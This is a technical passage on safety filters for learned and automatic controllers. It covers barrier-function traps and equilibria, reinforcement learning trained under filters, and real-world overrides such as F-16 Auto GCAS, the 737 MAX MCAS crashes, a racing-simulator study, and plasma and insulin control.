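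Once the losing set was known, repairing the controller also raised the mean reward from 2,434 to 3,861. Each collision carried a 2,000-point penalty, and about a quarter of the original runs included a collision, so avoiding collisions probably explains most of the gain.

The cars in this benchmark could change their relative speed by 100 m/s every second, about ten times the acceleration of gravity. Even from the fastest starting states, they needed only about 14 control steps to stop. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 steps to stop from 20 m/s, so a realistic version would require much longer searches unless the designer supplied the losing set.

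ReachECO also certified three spacecraft-docking controllers, from a larger starting region than the competition's and for more than 850 steps. These were weightless controllers, so the competition's own network remains unverified. One controller needed no changes, and another needed five changes although it had passed all its test runs. The third broke the speed rule in 24% of runs from the starting region, and its repair changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

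### Real dangers or artefacts?

The result for a simulated car steering past two obstacles is the hardest to interpret. The original controller completed 1,000 test runs without a failure, yet the proof failed after three steps. ReachECO took 42 seconds to change the steering in 39 cells, and the repaired controller passed. The test runs had almost never visited some of those cells.

Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the changes removed rare dangers or only satisfied bounds that were too loose. A thousand successful runs don't settle the question, because the second highway network also passed 1,000 runs before its designers, with a verifier's help, found thousands of simulated crashes.

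Some failures may also be false alarms caused by loose bounds. To save time, ReachECO merges all boxes in the same cell into one larger box, which adds states that the car can't reach. When a merged box fails, ReachECO repeats the step without merging and drops the failure if it disappears. It also checks a suspicious motion between two steps in 100 short segments instead of 10. These checks remove many false alarms, but ReachECO still has to fit each new set of states into a box, and the box can overlap an obstacle in places that no real trajectory reaches.

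An engineer could simulate many runs from the boxes that failed. A single collision would prove that the danger was real. If none occurred, splitting those boxes and repeating the proof might show that the original controller was safe there. Until then, accepting the 39 changes is reasonable, because an unnecessary correction in a few rarely visited cells does much less harm than a collision. Accepting the changes is harder to justify as the bounds get looser, since the repair may then forbid the reference action in many states where it would have been safe.

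## What the constraint costs in task performance

A constraint changes some of a controller's actions, so it usually changes how well the system does its task. The apparent drop in performance depends on whether an engineer compares the constrained controller with the unconstrained one, the best controller that is always safe, or the same controller under a less cautious constraint.

### One detour, three comparisons

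The point robot from the filter example shows the difference. It has to get past a disc of radius 1 centred at (3, 0) to reach the origin. Its controller proposes a velocity equal to the negative of its position, which always points straight at the origin. The robot starts just beside (6, 0), and its filter has a high gain, so it intervenes only very close to the disc. The robot drives up to the disc, slides around the edge until the way to the origin is clear, and then drives straight there.

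| Controller | Length of the route |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained, through the disc | 6.00 |
| Best safe controller | 6.34 |
| Filtered, disc of radius 1 | 6.74 |
| Filtered, disc enlarged to radius 1.5 | 7.24 |

With the enlarged disc, the route is 1.24 longer than the straight line. The obstacle accounts for 0.34 of this, which no safe controller can avoid. The controller adds another 0.40 because it doesn't plan ahead and turns only when it reaches the disc. The safety margin adds the remaining 0.50. Better sensors could reduce the margin, and a controller that plans ahead could avoid the 0.40.

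The comparison with the unconstrained controller is easy to misread because that controller's route of 6.00 goes through the obstacle. If the score includes a penalty for collisions, the constrained controller can score better, as the cruise controllers repaired by ReachECO did.

### A robot that stops before it arrives

A longer route is a mild loss. The same filter can also keep the robot from ever reaching its goal.

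If the robot starts exactly on the line through the disc's centre, it drives to (4, 0) and stays there. At that point h = 0 and the barrier condition is 2u₁ ≥ 0, so the robot may not move toward the disc. The controller proposes (−4, 0), and the closest allowed action is (0, 0). Since the robot doesn't move, the same proposal and correction repeat. The point (4, 0) is an undesired equilibrium, a place other than the goal where the filtered system comes to rest.

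Suppose a gust now pushes the robot a little way around the edge. Seen from the disc's centre, it is at an angle θ from its resting point, so its position is (3 + cos θ, sin θ). The filter removes the part of the proposed velocity that points into the disc and keeps the part along the edge, which gives

dθ/dt = 3 sin θ

For small angles, θ grows like e^(3t). A displacement of 0.001 becomes 0.1 in about 1.5 s, and the robot then slides around the disc and reaches its goal. If the gust instead pushes the robot straight back from the disc, the robot returns to (4, 0), because the filter lets h fall toward zero at the rate γ. The point (4, 0) is therefore a saddle, an equilibrium that attracts in one direction and repels in another.

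Only starting points exactly on the line behind the disc lead to this saddle, and on a real robot the slightest disturbance ends the standstill. The robot is still delayed, however, and takes 0.77 s longer to get away for every tenfold decrease in its sideways offset on arrival.

### Why one resting point always remains

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, work out where these undesired equilibria can lie. Whenever the filter intervenes, it holds dh/dt at exactly −α(h). At rest dh/dt is zero, so h must be zero too, and the point lies on the edge of the safe set. The filter's correction must also exactly cancel the motion the original controller would have caused. For the point robot, this happens wherever the controller would drive into the edge at a right angle. Neither condition depends on the gain or on the barrier function chosen to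 describe the region, so changing these can't remove an undesired equilibrium.

For a system with two state variables and a single bounded obstacle, Mestres and colleagues also prove that the number of undesired equilibria is odd if each one is either stable or a saddle. The total is 2l − 1, made up of l saddles and l − 1 stable equilibria, and l is at least 1, so there is always at least one saddle. In the proof, the trajectories that run into the saddles divide the area around the obstacle into l regions, each containing exactly one stable equilibrium. One of these is the goal, which leaves l − 1 undesired ones.

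The cause is geometric. The robot passes the obstacle on the left from some starting points and on the right from others. If its velocity varies continuously with its position, some starting point in between must lead to neither side. Mestres and colleagues rely on a result Koditschek published in 1987, that no continuous controller can both avoid a bounded obstacle and reach the goal from every safe starting point. So for the disc, one saddle is the best possible outcome.

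### Stable traps

An obstacle of another shape can trap the robot permanently. Suppose a long, straight wall with rounded ends lies across the point robot's path. The robot slides along the side away from the goal, getting closer to the goal until it stops at the point directly opposite it. If pushed in either direction along the wall, the robot slides back. Each rounded end has a saddle, so the wall has three undesired equilibria, in line with the theorem for l = 2. A robot that reaches the wall between the two saddles never gets to its goal.

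Mestres and colleagues give a similar example with a peanut-shaped obstacle, where the robot comes to rest in the dent. In another of their examples, no obstacle lies between the robot and its goal, the origin. The robot has to stay inside a disc of radius √10 around (0, 2), which contains the goal. Without the filter, its controller would bring it to the origin from any starting point, but along a wide curve. At (3, 3), on the edge of the disc, the controller commands the velocity (9, 3), which points straight out. The filter cancels this velocity entirely, so the robot stays at (3, 3). This equilibrium is stable, so the robot also ends up there from nearby starting points.

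Engineers usually judge a linear controller by its eigenvalues, which determine how quickly the unfiltered system settles but don't show whether adding a safety filter will create a stable trap. For a point robot and a circular obstacle, Mestres and colleagues prove that two controllers can have the same eigenvalues, yet one creates only a harmless saddle point once filtered while the other creates a stable trap. For a system with one actuator, they also construct an obstacle that creates a stable trap under every linear controller that stabilizes the system.

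### Safe motion that never settles

A filtered system can also keep moving without reaching its goal, like the drifting cart described earlier. Mestres and colleagues describe a three-dimensional system that circles forever on the surface of a spherical obstacle, a motion that exists for every gain and every barrier function. They also show that any linear system with fewer actions than state variables has a straight-line constraint under which some starting states lead to unbounded motion, whatever the controller.

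*Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (Kiss, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) examines the simplest case, with two state variables, one action and one straight-line constraint. While the filter holds the system at the constraint's limit, one variable remains free, and its deviations grow or shrink at a rate z. If z is negative, the system returns to its goal from every starting state, whatever the gain. If z is positive, a saddle point appears on the edge of the safe set, and from states beyond the saddle point the system drifts away along the limit without crossing it.

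One example is a car with electronic steering. The filter limits its sideslip, the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it travels, to 2 degrees on one side. The rate z changes sign at 12.9 m/s. At 10 m/s, z is −11.9 per second, and the car always returns to straight driving. At 30 m/s, z is 43.8 per second, and a car with no sideslip recovers only if its turning rate is between −5 and 29 degrees per second. Outside this range, the filter steers ever harder to keep sideslip within the limit, and the car turns ever faster.

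Without the filter, the same model returns to straight driving from every state, though it may exceed 2 degrees on the way. The filter therefore enforces the sideslip limit but makes the task fail entirely. The model has no limits on steering or tyre grip, but a real car would soon reach both, and the filter could then no longer guarantee even the sideslip limit. Kiss and colleagues recommend checking the sign of z before relying on a filter for recovery.

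That check is not enough for larger systems. Kiss and colleagues simulated a system with three state variables that was stable both with and without the filter active. From almost every starting state, it still oscillated forever because it kept switching between the two modes. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) gives conditions under which a filtered linear system settles at its goal, acquires undesired equilibria or diverges.

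### Removing the traps

A higher gain solves some of these problems. Mestres and colleagues prove that, around a bounded obstacle, a high enough gain keeps the motion bounded from any chosen bounded region of starting states. For systems with two state variables, it also rules out endless loops. It doesn't change how many undesired equilibria there are or which of them are stable.

The points where a safety filter can leave a robot stuck short of its goal depend on the original controller. For a circular obstacle and a linear system with two state variables and two independent actions, a designer can always find a controller that leaves only one such point, a saddle, which almost all trajectories avoid. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) automate the search in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*. At each update, they simulate 512 filtered runs and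 measure how far the robot stays from its goal. They then adjust the controller, the filter's gain and the weights that define which allowed action counts as closest to the controller's choice. They constrain the updates so that the unfiltered controller stays stable.

The tests used a simulated point robot. In a circular room, the initial controller had two undesired equilibria, one of them a stable trap, and the trained controller had none. With a circular obstacle, training removed the stable trap but left one saddle, as the theorem requires. In a space with five elliptical obstacles, the initial controller had three stable traps. After training, the only undesired equilibria left were unstable, and all the sampled runs reached the goal. Those runs can't rule out a small trap elsewhere. A point robot without inertia is also the easiest system to steer.

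Another remedy is to shrink the safe set until the original controller never drives the system out of it. Under that controller, the point robot always moves closer to its goal at the origin, so it never leaves a circle centered there once it is inside. The largest such circle that avoids the obstacle has radius 2. Inside it, the filter never intervenes and there are no undesired equilibria. But the robot may no longer start at (6, 0), or anywhere else more than 2 from its goal, and most of the safe space goes unused.

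### A policy that learns with the filter in place

Most of these examples add the filter to a controller that was designed without it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy trained with the filter in place can perform as well as the best policy that is always safe.

Their theorem concerns a perfect filter. An action is safe in state x if every state it might lead to belongs to the largest safe set. The filter turns a proposed action u into an executed action F(x, u), and it is perfect if it meets two conditions:

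- F(x, u) is safe for every proposal u.
- F(x, u) = u whenever u is already safe.

During training, the policy proposes u, the system executes F(x, u), and the policy receives the reward for the executed action. The learning algorithm treats the filter as part of the environment, which is one of the two arrangements that Markgraf and colleagues compared. The best return W that any policy can achieve in this filtered environment satisfies

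W(x) = max over all u of { r(x, F(x, u)) + β E[W(x′)] }

Here r is the reward, x′ is the next state, and β is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. For a policy without a filter that may choose only safe actions, the best return satisfies

W(x) = max over safe u of { r(x, u) + β E[W(x′)] }

By the first condition, F(x, u) is always a safe action, and by the second, every safe action is F(x, u) for some proposal u. The two maxima are therefore taken over the same actions. Because β is less than 1, each equation has only one bounded solution, so the best returns are equal. The deployed policy uses the same filter as in training, so it executes the same actions and keeps its return. If training stops within ε of the best return, the deployed policy's return is within ε of the best safe policy's.

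The filter's choice of safe action affects performance only until the policy learns to propose a better safe action itself. When the car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 41 m from the obstacle, every acceleration from −5 to −2.5 m/s² is safe. Suppose the policy proposes +2 m/s² and the filter substitutes full braking, at −5 m/s². If gentler braking would earn more reward, the policy can learn to propose −2.5 m/s², which the filter will let through.

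### What the theorem assumes

Every run has to start inside the largest safe set. The rewards must be bounded, and the system, the rewards and the filter must not change over time. Disturbances must in effect be bounded too, because otherwise the safe set may be empty.

The theorem also assumes that the learning algorithm converges. Oh and colleagues show that a proof of convergence for the unfiltered environment also holds for the filtered one if the algorithm still explores enough. Such proofs exist for simple cases, such as learning a table with one entry per state and action, but generally not for large neural networks. Training can therefore still end with a mediocre policy, with or without a filter.

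The perfect filter is the hardest condition to meet because it requires the exact largest safe set. The standard numerical method for computing that set doesn't scale beyond about six state variables, according to Oh and colleagues.

They describe the result as showing that the trade-off between safety and performance is not inherent. This is true relative to the best safe policy, but the theorem doesn't narrow the gap between that policy and the unconstrained one. In the table above, applying the theorem could eliminate the 0.40 that the filtered robot loses by not planning ahead, but the 0.34 for going around the disc would remain.

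### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. The robot was a small car with two driven wheels. In the Goal task, it had to reach a fixed point inside a walled square while avoiding four pillars. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle without crossing the surrounding wall.

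The car has 72 sensor readings in one task and 40 in the other, far too many to compute an exact safe set. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy and a network that estimates whether a state is safe. They built two filters from these. The value-based filter relies on the network's estimate. The rollout-based filter is a model predictive shield that simulates up to 100 steps ahead and accepts a proposed action only if the fallback policy can then bring the car almost to a standstill without a violation.

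The experiments compared policies trained with these filters against two baselines. One was soft actor-critic (SAC), the same learning algorithm without a filter, where each run ended at the first violation. The other was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations. Each method had five runs with different random seeds, each lasting 100,000 steps for Goal or 150,000 for Circle.

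| Method | Violations while learning the task | Return, Goal | Return, Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based filter | none | about the same as SAC | highest |
| Value-based filter | some, fewer than either baseline | about the same as SAC | about the same as SAC |
| SAC | most in Circle | high | lower than with the rollout-based filter |
| CPO | most in Goal | much lower | very low |

CPO needed far more steps than the other methods. With further training, it matched the return of the other methods in Goal and of SAC in Circle.

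The filter helped most in Circle, where the policy also learned faster with it. Driving faster earns more reward there but makes the car more likely to hit the wall. Oh and colleagues suggest that the rollout-based filter prevented these crashes and so let the car spend more of its training on useful driving. The filter made less difference in Goal, where the shortest route often avoids the obstacles anyway.

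The results support the claim that a filter need not lower the return, but they don't measure the gap the theorem is about, because nobody knows the return of the best safe policy in these tasks. The unfiltered baseline also lost reward when it hit something. The rollout-based filter isn't perfect in the theorem's sense, because it rejects any safe action after which its particular fallback policy can't stop the car.

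The violation counts also exclude the training of the fallback policy, which took 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times as many as learning a task. A designer can reuse the policy for many tasks, since the filter depends only on the car and the obstacles. The rollout-based filter predicted the car's motion with the same simulator that then moved the car, whereas on hardware its predictions would contain errors.

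### Why both results hold

The theorem on undesired equilibria shows that a filtered robot must have a resting point behind a disc, while the theorem of Oh and colleagues guarantees a return as good as the best safe policy's. The results differ because Mestres and colleagues keep the original controller fixed, so its output at (4, 0) is always (−4, 0), however long the robot has been standing there. A policy that learns with the filter gets no reward for that action and can learn to choose (0, 1) instead. This action is safe at the same point, so the filter leaves it unchanged, and the robot starts on a route of length 4.74 around the disc to the goal.

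The best safe policy has to pass on one side or the other, though. It goes one way from just above the line and the other way from just below it, so its action jumps at the line. Koditschek's result doesn't rule this jump out, because it applies only to continuous controllers. An ordinary neural network is continuous and can only approximate the jump. In a thin band of states around the line, its proposed actions have almost no sideways component, so the robot lingers there before it gets away. Training can make the band very narrow, and random variation in the actions also helps the robot leave it. Chen and colleagues' linear controllers are an intermediate case. After training with the filter, they no longer had stable traps, but they still had the saddle.

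The practical conclusion for designers is to train the policy with the filter it will have in use. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) reached the same conclusion in *Safety Filtering While Training*, based on simulations and flights with a Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized drone. Adding a filter only after training often makes the policy perform worse, whereas a policy trained with the filter can learn to account for it. In the earlier braking example, a policy trained with the shield could have learned to hold the car's speed at 42 m, which the shield allows, instead of alternating between full braking and acceleration.

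### When the safe set is too small

Oh and colleagues warn that a filter based on an unnecessarily small safe set can prevent good performance. Their argument also shows that if the filter accepts exactly the actions that keep the system inside a smaller safe set, the policy approaches the best return available within that set. Longer training can't recover any additional return that the larger safe set would have allowed.

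Sometimes this loss is small. In the earlier example, a car at 20 m/s that must assume it can brake at only 3 m/s² takes 6.7 s to cover the last 67 m before an obstacle. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² can hold its speed for the first 27 m and arrives after 5.3 s, so the cautious assumption adds 1.3 s to each stop.

A slightly larger safety margin can change the whole route. Suppose a robot 0.6 m wide has to pass through a gap 1 m wide, which leaves 0.2 m on each side. A margin of 0.15 m barely affects performance, but a margin of 0.25 m rules out the gap, so the robot has to take another route, however long, or give up the task.

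A low barrier gain also removes safe actions, even if the barrier function describes the largest safe set exactly. In the braking example, when the car is at 42 m, a gain of 1 per second prevents it from holding its speed, though it could still stop in time. A filter that removes safe actions isn't perfect, so Oh and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to it.

### When the requirements cannot all hold

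In some states, no action satisfies every condition the designer has set. The controller must still act, so the designer has to decide beforehand which condition to relax.

When safety conflicts with the task, controllers usually relax the task requirement. A common method is to add a slack variable s to the task condition only, as Majd and colleagues did for their wheeled robot. For the point robot, the task condition could require the squared distance to the goal to fall at a rate at least equal to its current value. At (4, 0), with the slack included, this means 8u₁ ≤ −16 + s, while the barrier condition requires u₁ ≥ 0. No u₁ satisfies both conditions without s. If s = 16, u₁ = 0 satisfies both, and the robot stands still at the edge of the disc.

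The slack variable makes the equations solvable but does not bring the robot closer to its goal. According to Mestres and colleagues, controllers that combine a barrier condition with a task condition of this kind can even bring the system to rest at an undesired equilibrium in the interior of the safe set. A plain filter creates such equilibria only on the set's edge.

Two safety conditions can also conflict. Suppose a robot should keep 1 m away from a person and 0.5 m away from a shelf, but has to pass between them where they are only 1.1 m apart. It falls short by 0.4 m in total, and the penalty on the slack variables decides how to divide this. The linear and quadratic penalties that Schoellig and colleagues recommend combining divide it differently:

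| Penalty | Distance from the person | Distance from the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | between 0.6 and 1 m, all equally good | the rest |
| Linear, person weighted 3 to 1 | 1 m | 0.1 m |
| Quadratic, equal weights | 0.8 m | 0.3 m |
| Quadratic, person weighted 3 to 1 | 0.9 m | 0.2 m |

If the person's distance is weighted more heavily than the shelf's, a linear penalty preserves the person's full distance as long as reducing the shelf's distance can cover the shortfall. A quadratic penalty always reduces both. If the designer wants the person to come first in every situation, a strict order of priority is clearer than any choice of weights. The controller first finds the smallest possible violation of the most important condition, then holds it at that value while minimizing the violation of the next one. It has to solve several optimization problems per step, and someone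 has to rank the conditions in advance.

Designers can find some conflicts between safety conditions and actuator limits before the system runs. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for linear systems with straight-line constraints. The method calculates in which states the filter's program has a solution, finds the lowest gain that works throughout a region, and identifies conflicts that no gain can resolve. In those cases the designer has to change the constraint or fit stronger actuators.

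The simplest rule is to stop, and Oh and colleagues' rollout-based filter depends on it. Stopping gives up the task, at least for a while. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new danger, so in these cases the designer needs another safe set to retreat to, such as a circling flight path or the hard shoulder. A stopped robot also needs a rule for starting again. If it has stood still for several seconds without reaching its goal, it may be at an undesired equilibrium, and planning a new route around the obstacle will help more than waiting.

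## Overrides in service: aircraft, drivers and learned controllers on hardware

Since 2014, the US Air Force has flown F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control from the pilot to keep the aircraft from flying into the ground. The pilot's command is the reference action that the system overrides.

Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path with a conventional model rather than a neural network, compares the path with a stored terrain map and flies a fixed escape manoeuvre. It is still a useful comparison because the pilot has the role that a trained network has in a filtered system. Both usually do the task well but occasionally choose a fatal action, and nobody can prove beforehand that either will avoid one.

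### A pull-up at the last instant

High g-forces can make a fighter pilot lose consciousness, and at night or in cloud a pilot can lose track of which way is up. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 26% of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to undamaged aircraft flying into the ground. Earlier systems only sounded a warning, which an unconscious pilot cannot respond to.

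Skoog's slides, *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, describe the calculation. The software collects terrain heights around the predicted path and keeps only the highest point at each distance, producing a two-dimensional profile. It then predicts an escape consisting of a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb. When that escape would only just clear the profile, the autopilot flies it and then returns control to the pilot. In the terms used earlier, Auto GCAS is a shield with one backup controller.

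An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 250 m/s, with its wings already level, needs about 210 m of height to stop its descent with a 5 g pull. Below 210 m, this manoeuvre can no longer save the aircraft. The pilot's command to keep diving is therefore acceptable at 400 m but forbidden about a second and a half later, when the aircraft reaches 210 m.

### Why preventing the collision ranks last

Skoog lists the design requirements in order of priority:

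1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

This order of priorities came out of 22 years of development on a research F-16, with more than 2,500 automatic recoveries and over 40 evaluation pilots. It appears to reverse the usual rule that safety comes before the task, since the system's purpose ranks third.

Under the first requirement, the system may act only if it is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes open-source versions for other aircraft, gives the example of an orientation sensor. If the software can't verify the sensor's readings, the system switches itself off, because pulling "up" based on a wrong orientation could fly the aircraft into the ground.

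The second requirement exists because pilots can turn Auto GCAS off. Suppose an early-acting version would prevent 98% of crashes when on, but its needless pull-ups annoy pilots into switching it off on one flight in five. If the danger is the same on all flights, it prevents only about 78% of crashes. A version that acts later and prevents 90%, but is always left on, would save more aircraft.

To find out how late the system should act to avoid being a nuisance, the developers asked pilots to fly toward terrain in different conditions and pull up when they reached their own comfort threshold. According to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), the pilots also rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The results gave a "nuisance budget", the window in which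 the system has to act. It runs from the point where an automatic recovery stops being a nuisance to the point where the best possible recovery would just clear the ground.

Earlier attempts defined a nuisance by height above the ground. Time works better because the height an aircraft loses in a second depends on its speed and dive angle. At 250 m/s, an aircraft loses 188 m in 1.5 s in a 30-degree dive, but only 33 m in a 5-degree descent. A height limit high enough for the steep dive would trigger constantly in low-level flight.

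In the flight tests that Skoog describes, the crew began with runs that left at least 4 s of spare reaction time, then reduced it to 3, 2 and 1.5 s, stopping sooner if they reached their comfort threshold. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base reported more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in over 141 flight hours. It also reported that a final flight was low enough to raise dust from the desert floor, yet the system did not activate needlessly.

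Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about their trust in the system and found that its avoidance of false alarms mattered most. The pilots also valued its use of a manoeuvre familiar from their training, and the two arrowheads on the head-up display that move towards each other as an automatic recovery approaches. Lyons and colleagues warn that the arrowheads could encourage pilots to fly closer to the ground. A system designed around pilots' earlier habits might then have to handle more dangerous flying than its designers assumed.

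### Counting the aircraft it saved

Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, said in December 2026 that automatic ground collision avoidance had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The manufacturer's page gives the same figures. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

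The totals differ partly because a "save" is a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) describes three incidents in which the system intervened in F-22 fighters. The Air Force's safety centre counted all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin's development division considered only one definite. The judgement is easier when the pilot was unconscious. Lockheed Martin describes a student who blacked out during a high-speed manoeuvre, came round while the aircraft was already rolling level, and added to the pull-up.

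A count of saves also leaves out any harm from needless activations. Comparing accident rates per flight hour before and after installation would give better evidence of the net effect. Still, a dozen aircraft recovered in service are much stronger evidence than most safety filters have.

Israel is about to install the system on its F-16s, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will fit it to two more types, the Super Hornet and the Growler. Slower aircraft need a different design because they climb poorly but turn tightly. The FAA VAIL Project's version for them chooses among a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn, and can leave the pilot in control until the last of these escapes is about to become unavailable. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (Altunkaya and Ozkol, 2025) replaces the fixed trigger with a higher-order barrier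 condition that adapts to flight parameters, also to avoid needless interventions.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: an override with a false reading

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed close to a stall. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too large an angle, called the angle of attack. MCAS in effect barred high angles of attack, overriding the reference, which was the pilots' command to keep the nose up.

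On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. The Indonesian accident investigators, KNKT, found that MCAS's only data feed was a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) adds that the aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight, but nobody corrected them because the defect entry was incomplete.

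*Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash* (Keneally, 2019) states that mechanics had replaced the sensor the day before the crash and that the new one was off by 21 degrees. An error that large can make an aircraft flying normally at 5 degrees appear to be at 26, well beyond the angle at which an airliner's wing stalls. MCAS applied a reasonable rule against stalling, but to an incorrect estimate of the aircraft's state.

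Enlarging the forbidden region, the usual remedy for sensor error, would have made MCAS act even more often. More frequent intervention is acceptable when the intervention is harmless, as slowing a robot down usually is. But pushing an airliner's nose down soon after take-off moves it toward the ground, which is another unsafe set, and MCAS had no check against this.

Pilots were supposed to counter false activations of MCAS. Boeing had followed official guidance in assuming that crews would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer, and the company had not tested repeated false activations in a simulator, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Repetition mattered because MCAS could push the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it. The flight manuals and training also did not explain MCAS,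 which KNKT said had made it harder for crews to respond (The Jakarta Post, 2019).

On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed after MCAS again acted on a false angle-of-attack reading. All 157 people on board died, and regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and shuts off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, so a 21-degree error in one sensor would now disable it. It acts only once for each high reading, and the pilots can always overpower it with the control column.

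Shutting off the override leaves the aircraft with no protection if a real stall threatens. Whether that is worth it depends on how often stalls threaten and how often sensors fail. Suppose a real danger arises on one flight in 100,000 and a sensor fails on one in 10,000. An override that relies on a single sensor would then act wrongly ten times for every time it was needed. The rarer the danger, the more reliable the evidence for it has to be before an override takes control.

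### Racing drivers and a learned filter

Auto GCAS waits until the last instant, but many of the filters described earlier intervene sooner and more gently. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches with 83 people in a car-racing simulator. The filters forbade leaving the track or touching another car, and the reference action was the driver's steering and pedal inputs.

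The simulator's equations of motion were not available, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a network Q(x, u). It estimates the smallest margin to the track edge or the nearest car that will occur after action u in state x, if the car afterwards does its best to stay safe. The value V(x) is the largest Q that any action can achieve. Training took more than three weeks and 12.8 million simulation steps. The smooth filter then applies the action closest to the driver's that satisfies

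Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x)

with γ between 0 and 1. If V is 2 m and γ is 0.9, the driver may take any action that keeps the predicted margin at 1.8 m or more. The filter acts 30 times a second, so this γ would still let the margin shrink by 96% within one second. Unlike the barrier conditions in earlier sections, this one needs no model while the car is driving, because the network has already learned the effect of each action. It also has no guarantee, since Q is only an estimate.

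The abrupt filter, a least-restrictive one, used the same network and gave full control to a learned fallback policy once V reached zero. A third group drove without a filter. Each group had 25 to 29 people with similar driving experience. Everyone drove for five minutes unaided, ten minutes in the assigned condition and five more unaided. Before the middle session, the researchers told all participants only that they might receive help from an AI, so that the expectation of help would affect every group.

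| Measure | Smooth filter compared with no filter | Smooth filter compared with abrupt takeover |
|---|---|---|
| All failures per minute | significantly fewer | no significant difference |
| Collisions alone | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Feeling of control | no significant difference | significantly stronger |
| Feeling of smoothness | no significant difference | significantly stronger |
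| Satisfaction | significantly higher | significantly higher |
| Lap time | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Drivers felt more in control with the smooth filter than with the abrupt one, even though the smooth filter intervened for more of the driving time (30.3% against 19.7%). It changed the driver's input less on average, by 0.184 against 0.305, on a scale where steering, throttle and brake each run from −1 to 1. Drivers therefore seem to care more about how far an override departs from the reference than about how often overrides happen.

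Oh and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the smooth filter does not compromise the driver's sense of control compared with driving unaided. The unaided group reported the highest average sense of control, and with groups of this size a comparison would often miss a difference smaller than about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The evidence for fewer failures and greater satisfaction is better. Participants also felt no motion and risked no injury, which limits what the study can show about real cars.

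The filter was weaker against collisions partly because the researchers did not train it against a hostile opponent. Such an opponent could swerve into the car at any moment, so a filter trained against one would prevent driving side by side and make overtaking impossible. The researchers also warn that drivers may rely on the filter and fail to develop their own skills.

The dislike of abrupt takeover is consistent with the fighter pilots' acceptance of Auto GCAS. A racing driver spends much of each lap close to the limit, so even a filter that acted only at the last moment was active for a fifth of the time. In ordinary flying, Auto GCAS almost never acts, and when it does the pilot may be unconscious. A designer should therefore consider how often the reference will approach the forbidden region before deciding whether to use abrupt takeover.

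### A fusion plasma and an insulin pump

In these cases a person supplied the reference action. Researchers have also put neural networks in direct control of hardware where a wrong action does damage, such as the powered prosthesis described earlier.

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, controlled the plasma in DIII-D, a fusion research machine in San Diego that holds hot gas in a magnetic field. Fusion works better at higher pressure, but higher pressure also makes a tearing instability more likely, in which the magnetic field lines break and reconnect and the plasma may escape. The reference is therefore high pressure, and the forbidden region is the set of states where tearing is likely.

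One network, trained on past experiments, predicted the plasma's pressure and likelihood of tearing 25 ms ahead. A second learned to adjust the heating beams and the plasma's shape. During training, its reward was the pressure if the predicted likelihood of tearing was below a threshold, and a penalty instead if it was above. High pressure therefore could not make up for exceeding the threshold at the same step, as it could have if the designer had only subtracted a small fixed penalty from the pressure.

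On the real machine, the controller kept the predicted likelihood below the threshold while maintaining good confinement, even in conditions that favour tearing. This shows that a constraint learned from a predictive model can carry over to hardware. It is weaker evidence that the controller is reliable, because the experiments covered few plasma discharges and no separate filter enforced the threshold. If the predictor underestimates the danger, nothing will make the controller lower the pressure.

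Insulin delivery has a losing set similar to the braking car's. A pump cannot take back insulin it has delivered, and that insulin keeps lowering blood glucose for hours. A dose that seems right for the current glucose level can therefore make dangerously low glucose unavoidable later, unless the person eats. To prevent this, a controller must sometimes reject the dose that would bring glucose to its target fastest.

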